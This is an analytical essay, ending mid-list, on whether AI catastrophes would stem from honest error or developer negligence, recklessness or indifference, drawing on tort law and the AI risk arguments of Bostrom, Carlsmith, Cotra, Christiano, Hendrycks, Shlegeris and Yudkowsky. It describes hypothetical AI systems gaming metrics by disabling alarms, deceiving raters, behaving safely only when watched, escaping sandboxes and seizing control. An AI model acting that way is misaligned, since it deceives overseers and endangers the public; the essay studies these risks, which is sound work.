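# Negligence and indifference, rather than honest error, in AI catastrophe scenarios

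## What separates honest error from negligence, recklessness and indifference

Many AI researchers, and some of the people who run AI companies, think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. The usual argument is that developers will try hard to make a very capable system safe and fail because nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. But companies also cause disasters by skipping precautions they know about, or by seeing a warning and carrying on. People who study AI safety, law and industrial accidents ask how much of the danger from AI comes from technical difficulty and how much from carelessness.

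A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan counts OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses methods, that its developer did not intend. Ramakrishnan's examples range from an OpenAI agent that spent $31 of its user's money on eggs without being told to, to a model that escaped its developer's systems and caused trouble outside. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. California and New York now require frontier developers to have one.

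### One accident, four versions

A hypothetical frontier developer called Tarn releases a model that looks after computer systems for electricity companies. The model has passed every test in Tarn's safety framework. Three months later, copies instructed to keep the number of open fault reports low start switching off the fault alarms at several companies. Nobody notices until a winter storm overloads the lines, and the resulting blackout kills several hundred people.

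In the first version of the case, Tarn makes an honest error because it did what a careful expert would have done with what was known at the time. It ran the tests that specialists recommend, gave outside testers two months with the model and watched a small trial at one power company. The model behaves this way only after weeks of managing several linked networks at once, and no one had seen this behavior or thought to test for it. Tarn withdraws the model on the day it learns about the alarms.

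Now suppose that a paper from the year before had described models that hide faults to meet a target, and had supplied a test that takes two weeks to run. Nobody at Tarn read the paper, ran the test or thought of the danger. Tarn was negligent, because a competent specialist would have known of the paper.

In another version of the case, Tarn's engineers do run the test, and the model switches off alarms in three runs out of forty. They tell the executives, who accept that the same thing could happen at a customer's site and hear that a fix would take six weeks. The executives are reckless in releasing the model on schedule anyway because a rival is about to launch.

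A case of indifference has the same three bad runs but no deliberation. Tarn's release meeting has one item on risk, which is whether a failure would cost Tarn money. The contract leaves all losses with the power companies, so the answer is no, and the engineers' report goes into a folder. No one at the meeting decides that the risk of a blackout is worth running, because that risk plays no part in the decision.

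An outsider who saw only the blackout and the passed tests could not tell these stories apart. They differ in what Tarn's staff knew or could easily have found out, and in whether harm to strangers mattered to them at all when they decided.

### What a reasonable developer owes

Courts have been sorting cases like this since *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), which Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* reprints. A landowner had built a hayrick near a neighbor's cottages, and for five weeks people warned him that it might catch fire. His stock was insured, and he said he would chance it. He did cut a chimney through the rick, but it burst into flames anyway and the fire destroyed the cottages. His lawyers argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. The court rejected this, reasoning that individual judgment varies as much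 as the length of people's feet, and held him to the caution of a man of ordinary prudence.

Under the reasonable-person standard, a person is negligent if he takes less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances, however sincerely he tried. So a developer can mean well and still be negligent, and an "honest error" requires competence as well as good faith. The standard also protects people who do take care. The jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes, in an 1881 passage reprinted by Open Casebook, held that a prudent man is answerable only when "he fails to exercise the foresight of which he is capable". *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, an article in Tech Policy Press, however, compares AI with dynamite blasting, where a serious danger may remain even if everyone involved uses reasonable care.

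*Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on legal fault in AI, explains that US courts expect people with special skill to use care that matches it, so Tarn should be compared with a competent AI developer. The harder issue is what such a developer could have foreseen. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that foreseeability will be the main obstacle to proving negligence, because AI agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. It also warns against letting developers confidently forecast the benefits while claiming that the harms were unforeseeable.

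How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from the American judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour broke away from a Manhattan pier, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and sank. Tugs close by had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but the barge's attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier and nobody was on board to see the leak. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if she did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

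B < P × L.

Hand held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He reasoned partly that other people might well handle the barges without enough care in such a busy wartime harbor, and a reasonable actor has to allow for such carelessness.

Suppose the two-week test would cost Tarn $2 million in staff time and delay, a blackout would do $10 billion of damage, and the test would lower the chance of a blackout by 1 in 1,000. The test would then prevent an expected loss of $10 million (the damage multiplied by the reduction in risk). That is five times the test's cost, so Tarn had a duty to run it. If the reduction were only 1 in 10,000, the test would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, and Tarn could skip it without fault. Litigants sometimes argue this way. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* describes a suit against Scripto, a maker of lighters, in which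 the plaintiff compared the $50 million cost of childproofing with $200–270 million in avoidable harm, and the Illinois Supreme Court agreed that a jury could infer negligence.

Following common practice does not rule out negligence. *Operational Agency* quotes Hand's 1932 remark that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. If every frontier developer skipped the two-week test, that would be some, but not conclusive, evidence that skipping it was reasonable. This qualification is important in an industry with a handful of leading firms, where a few companies can set the custom.

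### When the loss is enormous and nobody agrees on the probability

The formula works tolerably for barges, though Hand had doubts even there. In the Second Circuit's *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), about a truck that skidded on ice, he wrote that the burden of care is the only one of the three quantities anyone can estimate. He called attempts to calculate the other two "illusory", useful at most for showing which factor decides a case. In *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, the legal scholar Richard Wright found that Hand mentioned the test in eleven opinions over five decades as a federal judge and applied it in none.

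This problem is much worse for an AI catastrophe. Suppose the loss would be $10 trillion, and a six-month delay costing $1 billion would remove the risk. The delay is worth its cost only if the probability of catastrophe, P, is above 1 in 10,000. An adviser who puts P at 1 in 100 gets an expected loss of $100 billion and would favor the delay, while one who puts it at 1 in a million gets $10 million and would oppose it. Lighter manufacturers can look up how often children start fires, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes, so the disagreement about P outweighs everything else in the calculation.

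Averaging the two advisers' estimates helps less than it might seem to. If a board gives the pessimist only a 1 in 100 chance of being right, the combined probability is still about 1 in 10,000, which is just enough to require the delay. Nearly all of that probability comes from the pessimist's estimate. The obvious objection is that someone can always supply a more frightening number, so this rule would let the most frightened forecaster decide.

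The arithmetic stops being useful when the harm is extinction. If a life is valued at about $10 million, the deaths of eight billion people come to $80 quadrillion. A $1 billion precaution then pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 80 million, a change too small for any forecasting method to distinguish from zero. Forgoing advanced AI altogether, at an assumed cost of $80 trillion, would pay for itself if it lowered the chance by 1 in 1,000. The burden of precaution is also disputed. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law suits AI partly because it can take account of a model's benefits to people other than its maker, and delaying a model that speeds up medical research loses lives as well as money.

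When informed people disagree widely about a system's risk, it is much easier to call a developer negligent for failing to investigate the risk than for deciding to build. If their estimates of the chance of a $10 trillion disaster range from one in a hundred to one in a million, even the lowest estimate implies an expected loss of $10 million. A $2 million test that could narrow the range therefore looks worthwhile even to the optimist, unless the optimist has good reason to think it would reveal little.

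### Not knowing and not caring

The *Vaughan* landowner was more than negligent in modern terms, because he had heard the warnings. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, most clearly states the difference between recklessness and negligence. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", while a negligent person "should be aware" of such a risk but is not. For both, the Code also requires a gross deviation from proper conduct, so criminal negligence requires a worse lapse than civil negligence.

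Civil courts draw the line less sharply. The US Supreme Court noted in 1994, in a passage that the Second Circuit quoted in *In re Rudrakumaran* (2013), that civil law generally also considers people reckless if they ignore a danger so obvious that they should have known of it. The criminal version is more useful for thinking about AI companies because it depends on whether anyone there noticed the danger, and an investigator can look for evidence of that in memos and testimony.

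Taking a known risk is reckless only if the risk is also unjustifiable. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which follows the Model Penal Code, gives the example of a surgeon, who may knowingly create a substantial risk for a proper purpose. A developer that releases a model despite a known danger can make the same defense, and whether it succeeds depends on what the release was for and what safer options there were.

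Indifference is not a separate category in this scheme. The closest civil-law category is gross negligence, which the Massachusetts jury instruction *Gross Negligence* describes as an extreme departure from reasonable care, amounting to indifference to the duty to avoid harm. A plaintiff does not have to prove recklessness. Jurors may ask whether the defendant persisted in clearly negligent conduct for a noticeable time, was impatient with reasonable precautions or was deliberately inattentive, and they may add several small failures together. They should also expect more care where the potential harm is greater. Under this test, the folder of unread results at Tarn's release meeting would count against the company even if no executive ever learned about the three bad runs.

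In Hand's terms, the negligent Tarn never estimates P because it has not looked. The reckless Tarn has a fair idea that P × L is larger than B and goes ahead anyway. The indifferent Tarn compares B with w × P × L, where w is the weight it gives to other people's losses. If w is one hundredth, the $10 million of expected harm in the earlier example shrinks to $100,000, and a $2 million test seems far too expensive. Indifference violates the impartiality that *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* argues is part of the formula's appeal, the principle that nobody should treat other people's interests as if they mattered less than their own.

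In practice the categories overlap. A company that does not care about outsiders has little reason to read the research that would have warned it, so indifference often leads to negligence. Carelessness is a convenient word for negligence, recklessness and indifference together. Staff who do care can also gradually become careless, as each harmless breach of a safety rule makes the next one seem normal, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

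### A taxonomy built on accountability

In *TASRA*, the Berkeley computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023) sort the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is responsible and what those people expected. They borrow the method from fault trees, which safety engineers use to make sure they have covered every way a system can fail. They assume AI has caused such harm, then ask yes-or-no questions. Each answer either assigns the harm a type or leads to the next question.

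| Question about the AI's creators | Answer | Risk type |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did they expect a major impact on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | No | 4. Willful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization |
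| Were they acting for a state? | Yes | 6. State weaponization |

The "flash crash" of 2010 is a real case of diffusion of responsibility. Trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market in minutes. Critch and Russell mostly invent stories for the other types. In one story about an impact bigger than expected, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to train its filters, and the collection leaks and spreads around the world. In one about an impact worse than expected, a company with a billion users releases an email assistant that learns from how often people send its drafts. Users send more of them when the assistant makes them nervous about the other person, so it gradually teaches a large part of the population to distrust one another. The creators later wish they had asked users how they felt about their email.

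These two types can include negligence, even though they look like honest error, because Critch and Russell sort by what the creators expected, whereas negligence depends on what they should have expected. A developer that searched hard for the danger is therefore in the same category as one that never looked, provided that neither saw it coming. The email company means well, but it could still be negligent, since adding one survey question takes almost no effort and a competent designer might well have known that a system trained on use alone can drift away from what is good for its users.

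Willful indifference covers harm that an AI system's creators anticipate but do not intend, as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. *TASRA* illustrates this with a story about X-corp, whose automated A/B testing system tries out variations of its product and keeps whichever brings in more users. The system learns to win users by causing them to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the tests benefit users, but it never seems convenient to change such a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an audit by an outside nonprofit. The testing system is too opaque for the auditors to analyze, no regulation requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and X-corp's defenders say that no technology could. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp keeps growing and harming its users.

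Nobody in the story wants the harm, and it is unclear whether anyone in charge has even established that it exists. The Massachusetts questions about persistence and deliberate inattention therefore fit X-corp better than the comparison with executives who read a test report and overruled it. The system's opacity also helps X-corp, because a company that cannot see what its system is doing can truthfully say it never knew.

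The type 4 label fits less well when a careful developer knows the danger, works hard to reduce it and fails. In 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement, which Critch and Russell quote, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If a company's leaders believe that of their own product, then under Critch and Russell's decision tree any resulting accident is type 4, however much the company spent on precautions. The tree has no separate category for the careful developer, although many arguments about AI risk are about that kind of developer.

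Critch and Russell argue that indifference is a separate route to disaster and also makes unexpectedly large and unexpectedly bad impacts more likely. Even when some employees detect a risk, they argue, it is hard to get a company to change a profitable strategy without some prospect of exposure or outside intervention.

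## How careful a developer the main AI risk arguments assume

Critch and Russell's decision tree doesn't include a careful developer who fails, but one of the best-known stories about AI risk is about such a developer. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines researchers who test their system thoroughly, get excellent results and cause a disaster by releasing it. Other writers' arguments differ from his and from each other. Some start from companies that make only the obvious efforts, and some hardly mention effort at all.

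### Bostrom's careful testers

Bostrom's story opens with years of ordinary automation. A driverless truck hits oncoming traffic, a military drone fires on civilians, and investigators blame the machines' poor judgment. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, so people conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer. Then a research group makes progress toward general machine intelligence. Its members are "carefully testing their seed AI in a sandbox environment", which means running an early version in a closed setting. The system cooperates and shows good judgment. After some adjustments the results are as good as they could be, and the researchers let it out.

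In what he calls a treacherous turn, the system behaves cooperatively while it is weak, then acts on its own aims, which its makers never intended, once it is strong enough. This can happen without any early deception. For example, a system that aims to make the project's sponsor happy might give helpful answers and earn money until it is capable enough to work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the aim more reliably. Either way, good behavior in the sandbox is poor evidence that the system will behave well outside it. Investigating a failure might not help either, since a system could malfunction in a way that leads engineers to trust its successor.

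The argument depends on the researchers testing carefully, because if they had skipped their tests, a reader could blame the disaster on that. But they are not diligent in every respect. A diligent developer stops when its precautions prove inadequate, and these researchers work in a field where "Too much has been invested to pull back now". Careers and whole industries depend on going ahead.

Whether a team's mistake is honest error or negligence also depends on when the team made it. A team that trusted its sandbox results in 2013 had some excuse for not knowing why those results might mislead. Bostrom's warning has now been in print for twelve years, so a team that does the same today looks more like the negligent version of Tarn.

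### Carlsmith on the decision to release

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, spends a whole section on why anyone would release a dangerous system. His argument has six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as given. By 2070:

1. Developers will be able to build, at a feasible cost, AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science or military strategy), that make plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve.
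2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage between them.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
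6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

He put the chance of all six at about 5% in April 2021, and at more than 10% a year later.

The third premise is about technical difficulty, while the fourth also depends on how developers behave. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with planes. If engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would expect people to stop flying rather than crash constantly. AI companies also have reasons for caution. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, and a large enough AI disaster would kill the executives responsible along with everyone else. Carlsmith therefore assumes that developers will be fairly careful. He writes that even "very incautious and socially-irresponsible actors" are likely to test a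 system extensively, and he does not expect anyone to deliberately release one that is plainly failing to do what they want.

In his account, developers release misaligned systems anyway because of what they believe and what they value. Their beliefs depend on how much effort they put into gathering evidence, how good their tests are and whether the system is deceiving them. Their values affect how they weigh legal costs and harm to themselves and others against profit, power, prestige, the hope of curing diseases and the fear that a rival will get there first.

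Suppose, to use invented numbers, that releasing a system is worth $5 billion to a company and carries a 5% chance of a $1 trillion loss that falls entirely on other people. The expected loss is $50 billion, ten times the benefit. The company will still release the system if it sincerely believes the chance is below 0.5%, which could be honest error or negligence depending on how hard it looked. It will also do so if it gets the probability right but counts less than a tenth of other people's losses. Smaller failings can combine to produce the same result. A company that believes the chance is 2% and counts a fifth of the loss will calculate an expected cost of $4 billion and release the system.

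Carlsmith also expects developers to become more numerous and more varied. Even if many are cautious and responsible, some probably will not be. Those who spend less on alignment may increase their systems' capabilities faster, which either pushes the others to cut back or leaves the most powerful systems with the least careful companies. He does not treat this as inevitable. He notes that drug companies also compete to be first without a general collapse in safety, possibly because regulation, liability and market forces prevent it.

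Some of the people who take the risk in his account might have good reasons. He compares advanced AI to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans. They will design vaccines in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if they saw a way to get more of both. During a bad pandemic, somebody would surely put them to work. That person would knowingly take a serious risk, but might be able to argue, as a surgeon can, that the purpose justifies it, so the decision is not obviously reckless.

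In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, Carlsmith counts developers' strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes as a reason to doubt his fourth premise, that the damage will reach that scale. He gives only a 40% chance that damage on that scale would go on to disempower humanity. More care would therefore weaken the fourth premise but not remove it, because good behavior in tests may be a poor guide to behavior in a changing world, and because nearly every developer would have to take more care.

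### Cotra's deliberately low bar

Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, states her assumptions about developers outright. A fictional company, Magma, trains a model called Alex to do scientific research, using human ratings and automatic measures of success as rewards. Two of her three assumptions are about conduct:

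- "Racing forward" means that AI companies train the most powerful models they can, without pausing before they reach models that could defeat all of humanity.
- "Naive safety effort" means that they work hard on everyday safety but take "only the most basic and obvious actions" against an AI takeover.

The third assumption is that training this way on a large enough scale produces models that can advance science on their own. She argues that if all three assumptions hold, a takeover is more likely than not.

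Magma is a fairly conscientious company. It does not want its model, Alex, to lie, break the law or promote hatred. When its researchers find bad behavior, they change the training data or the rewards, retrain the model, test it on fresh cases and keep monitoring. But human raters make systematic mistakes, so a model can sometimes earn a higher reward by telling them what they want to hear. A sufficiently capable model will learn to do this, and to look safe whenever people are checking. If Alex tries to seize control too early and gets caught, Magma penalizes the attempt, which makes Alex more patient. Eventually, no test Magma's researchers can set up reveals a problem.

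Cotra says she makes the two assumptions about conduct "not because I believe they are true". In her experience, discussions of AI takeover turn into arguments about whether people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to establish first what would happen if they did very little. She also says she is not claiming a takeover is extremely hard to avoid, which readers can easily miss because her story ends as badly as Bostrom's.

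She thinks the assumptions could prove accurate. Powerful models would bring large economic and military advantages, the evidence of danger might stay ambiguous until very late, and there would be strong pressure to interpret it optimistically. If companies race, the least cautious will be in front, and their systems may get only a naive safety effort.

Cotra reports that many machine learning researchers in 2022 thought AI takeover was unlikely and expected ordinary safety work to prevent it. Magma could therefore answer a charge of negligence by arguing that it met the standard of its profession, though that standard might itself have been too low. A company that acted the same way after its own researchers had accepted Cotra's argument would have a much weaker defense.

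Her colleague Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* that if current methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely by default, even if people build and deploy them "with good intentions". But people with good intentions can still be negligent, and his claim applies only to a world without specific countermeasures. Neither he nor Cotra says in these pieces how a diligent developer would do.

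### When the argument hardly mentions developers

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes a catastrophe that develops across a whole economy. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing whatever they can measure. Increasingly, companies raise profits by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice and fix these problems, but the system eventually becomes too complex for human reasoning to correct. In the second part, training produces some systems that seek influence and selects for them, because doing a job well is a good way to gain influence. They stay useful until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock, when many of them fail together and society cannot recover.

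No company in Christiano's account skips a test or ignores a memo, and the few remarks on effort suggest that people try reasonably hard. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time despite "a really concerted effort" to prevent it. He expects people to understand the danger in general terms but put off an expensive response until they get a clear warning. Diligence can even backfire, because if engineers are good at catching small failures early, there may never be a medium-sized one to alarm everyone else.

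He was more explicit in his replies to comments on the post. He assumed that some people would try to make AI safe and was describing the most probable ways for them to fail, though his median expectation was that they would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. He thought people being "asleep at the wheel", like war or very rapid progress, would make matters worse but was not the source of the problem. He didn't want readers who rejected one of these factors to conclude that they had ruled out the underlying risk. Christiano says much the same in the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*: if you take away almost every factor he mentions, "you'd be left with some risk". This is a much weaker claim than Cotra's "more likely than not".

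Many shorter versions of the argument leave out developers. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) reconstructs the usual argument from her reading and conversations with people who worry about AI. In that argument, if people build superhuman AI systems, those systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be very bad for humans, and so the future will probably be very bad. None of these premises concerns how hard anyone tried to prevent that outcome.

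Her objections show where developers' care might matter. If strongly goal-driven systems tend to cause damage, customers have a reason to prefer less goal-driven ones, and companies worried about safety might find it easy to supply them. She adds that the market would probably still produce systems with more independence than is good for society, since some of the harm falls on people other than the developers and their customers. So the short version of the argument needs a further premise, that developers either cannot find a safer design or will not choose one. Those are very different claims, and it is hard to tell what to fix without knowing which one the argument assumes.

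### Expert organizations and careless ones

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) treats the conduct of organizations as a separate source of risk, alongside malicious use, competitive races and "rogue" AI systems that escape control. Its section on organizations starts with the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, as a reminder that accidents can happen "even with the best expertise and intentions". A few paragraphs later, it uses the same disaster to show the effects of "organizational negligence".

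Both descriptions can be true, but a reader who remembers only the first will think that accidents like this happen to organizations that did everything right, which is not so in most of the cases Hendrycks and colleagues give. At Chernobyl, an inadequately prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. At a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, poor maintenance and a procedural failure let anthrax escape, and at least 66 people died. Their AI example is harder to classify. During a code cleanup, researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the sign of the reward they were using to train a model, and overnight it learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text. Even careful people make mistakes like that, though a careful organization might have had a safeguard that stopped the training run.

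There is no such doubt about the company in their fictional story. It has a chief risk officer only because regulation requires one. When the officer warns that the next model could help criminals break into critical systems, the other executives reply that competitors do much less about safety. After the release, an inexperienced hacker uses the model to get further into a large bank's network than anyone had before. The company blocks that kind of help but changes nothing fundamental. When the officer asks to delay the next model, the chief executive answers that things turned out fine last time. The officer resigns, cannot speak publicly because of a non-disparagement agreement, and is replaced by someone more agreeable. Terrorists then use the next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from government systems. After the bank attack, the executives know about a specific danger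 and go ahead anyway, which is at least close to recklessness. The story doesn't depend on any unsolved problem about controlling AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues use Challenger and Chernobyl to argue that catastrophes happen even when competition is weak. This usefully corrects the idea that carelessness comes only from racing. But they also describe a launch culture at NASA in which keeping up the pace of launches took priority over safety, so an organization can put itself under production pressure even without a rival.

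The remedies they propose match the problems they describe: outside testers, an internal audit team that reports to the board, a risk officer who reviews major decisions, and at least 30 percent of research scientists working on safety. They point out that some organizations run reactors and aircraft carriers without catastrophe, but they do not think copying those organizations would be enough for AI. They treat controlling rogue systems as a separate, more technical problem, so they are not committed to the view that good management would make AI safe.

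### Shlegeris's four regimes

Buck Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, asks what safety researchers should plan for, given that they do not know how careful the developers will be. Shlegeris, who works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes four regimes:

- In the safety case regime, a developer tries to keep the overall risk very low. He usually takes this to mean less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if a model tries fairly hard to get around the safety measures.
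- A rushed reasonable developer takes the risk seriously but is in such a hurry that it cannot be thorough or err on the side of caution.
- A rushed unreasonable developer is incompetent at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In an existential war, the developer's side is fighting an enemy and considers an AI takeover no worse than defeat.

He thinks competition will probably keep developers from meeting the first standard, and that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead. Taking the risk during an existential war is hard to call careless, because people who expect to lose everything anyway may have weighed it accurately. But bystanders who would have survived the war also bear the risk.

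The essay's title refers to a version of the third regime in which ten employees are very worried about misalignment, while the company around them talks about AI risk in general but does little about misalignment. Shlegeris thinks such a company could easily exist. The clear leader in AI might be this irresponsible, and if many companies are deploying powerful systems at once, at least some of them very likely will be. He argues that the ten could still substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful, particularly with help from the larger number of concerned people outside. They would have little influence within the company, so their measures would have to use few resources and make almost no work for colleagues, so that the company found it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

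This is more plausible than it may sound, because an indifferent company still takes some precautions. Even the indifferent version of Tarn would have run the blackout test if the test had cost less than $100,000.

Zac, a commenter, replied that Shlegeris "far overestimates" the influence and resources of safety staff at a company like this. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten safety staff having 3% of the company's computing power. Ten people among a thousand researchers might expect 1%, and another commenter, Rohin, suggested 0.3%, since the company would value their work less than other people's. Rohin's main objection was that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work, though Rohin later allowed for an exception. Others added that the company might restrict what the ten can see, or learn to stop hiring people who worry about misalignment.

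The objections are strongest if the ten researchers are chosen at random, and one defender of the proposal conceded that some of the group would need unusual hustle and political skill. The objections are also stronger if the company is hostile to safety work than if it is merely indifferent. Nobody in the exchange had data on how such groups have fared, so the disagreement rests on differing impressions of how large AI companies work.

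### What an argument gains and loses by granting diligence

An argument for AI risk is stronger if it assumes careful developers, provided that extra care never increases the risk. If diligent developers would face a 20% chance of catastrophe, careless ones would face at least 20%, so a skeptic cannot rebut the argument by predicting that companies will behave well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have this advantage because they hold that even careful developers would fail. Cotra's argument lacks it, since a high risk under minimal effort is compatible with a low risk under serious effort.

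It is usually reasonable to suppose that a careless developer runs more risk than a careful one, but there are exceptions. In Christiano's scenario, engineers fix small problems promptly and so lose a useful warning. A sloppy company whose products misbehave in obvious ways may also lose its customers before it builds anything dangerous.

Choosing a remedy also requires estimating the risk with careless developers. If that risk is 25%, making every company diligent would lower it by only five percentage points, to 20%, and removing the rest would require new science or a decision not to build. If it is 80%, getting companies to take precautions that experts already know about would remove three-quarters of the danger. The argument about diligent developers is equally sound in both cases. But a reader who has heard only this argument may conclude that audits, liability and whistleblower protection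 hardly matter, even though its author left out carelessness just to make the case harder to dismiss. Someone who has read only Cotra could make the opposite mistake and assume that better habits would be enough.

| Argument | Care that developers take | Does the conclusion survive less care? | Does it survive more care? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: treacherous turn | Thorough testing, but little willingness to stop | Yes | Yes, if the extra care is only more testing of behavior; no, if developers hold back until they have better evidence |
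| Carlsmith: power-seeking AI | Extensive testing, with caution varying between developers | Yes, with a higher probability | In weaker form, unless nearly every developer is careful and the tests are good enough |
| Cotra: takeover without countermeasures | Serious work on everyday safety, only basic steps against takeover | Yes | Left open; she does not claim that it would |
| Christiano: gradual loss of control | Mostly unstated; people try, but delay expensive measures | Yes | As a possibility, with a lower probability |
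| Grace's outline of the basic case | Unstated | Yes | Depends on whether safer designs are available and useful |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: organizational risks | Ranges from expert and well-meaning to box-ticking | Yes | Accidents continue, but fewer become catastrophes |

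## The view that even careful developers would fail

Most of the arguments covered so far become weaker if developers take more care. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, think more care would make almost no difference to their argument. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains, they argue in the book that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, and they expect everyone to die as a result.

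In *Book Review*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz supplies some conditions that the title leaves out. The claim is about superintelligence, meaning AI smarter and more capable than humans, built in anything like present conditions with anything close to current techniques. Yudkowsky thinks alignment, giving a system the aims its developer intends, is possible. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He doubts that anyone can work out what the textbook would contain before a mistake kills everyone.

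### Three premises

The argument starts from the fact that developers do not choose a modern AI system's aims directly. The book's second chapter is titled "Grown, Not Crafted", and its online *Resources for Chapter 2* stress how little these systems resemble handwritten software. A training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network in whatever direction improves its score, a method called gradient descent. The score depends only on what the system does. If a system that wants to help people and a system that wants high ratings behave identically on every training task, they get the same score, and training does not favor either one. A careful developer can rule out some bad aims by setting better tasks and grading them more accurately, but many others will still fit the same good behavior. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favored people who left more descendants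 but still produced people who use birth control.

The second premise is that methods tested on weaker systems may fail on stronger ones, as they do in Bostrom's sandbox story. A much more capable system will have options that it never had in training. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an online reply to the book, gives the example of an AI that could replace people with puppets that tell it how helpful it is. No training task offers that option, so the system has not learned to reject it through rewards or penalties.

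AI companies partly acknowledge this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in the company's current ones. Yudkowsky and Soares distrust that kind of inference, and the report itself lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The evaluation group METR later agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

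Engineers usually deal with surprises like these by failing and trying again. According to the third premise, the first serious failure of a superintelligence may leave nobody able to try again. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the family physician Mark Huntington (2026) compares this to nuclear war, which deterrence prevented because even the winner would have lost. He writes that superintelligence similarly offers "no second chance to correct miscalculations".

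The argument depends heavily on this third premise. If developers could survive a few bad failures, they could find out what aims their training had really produced and change their methods. They already learn from small failures in today's models, so Yudkowsky and Soares need the second premise to explain why those lessons might not be enough.

### What follows for negligence

If all three premises are true, a careless company and a careful one would cause the same disaster, and negligence would mainly make it happen sooner. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), someone asked Yudkowsky whether his pessimism came mainly from technical or social problems, and he answered "Technical difficulties." He said that even if people cooperated far better, somebody else would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and kill everyone "3 months or 2 years later".

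Besides its technical claims, that answer assumes that the careful developers and their governments cannot stop everyone else. This is a fairly modest assumption about society. Suppose thirty companies could build a dangerous system and each is 95% likely to hold back. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all thirty hold back is only about 21%. The remedy therefore has to cover everyone, and MIRI has proposed a moratorium lasting decades.

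Yudkowsky and Soares think even careful attempts to build a superintelligence with current methods will end in disaster. If they are right, a diligent developer, which stops when its precautions prove inadequate, would never make the attempt, so it would not cause the disaster. An executive who accepted their premises and built one anyway would be at least as reckless as Tarn's executives. One who studied the premises competently and rejected them might be making an honest error. Carelessness therefore still matters on this view, but it lies in the decision to build rather than in a missed test.

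### The six dimensions

Yudkowsky also thinks developers fall far short of the care the problem demands. He wrote *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* in 2017, and MIRI published it in 2022. An adequate project, in his sense, has:

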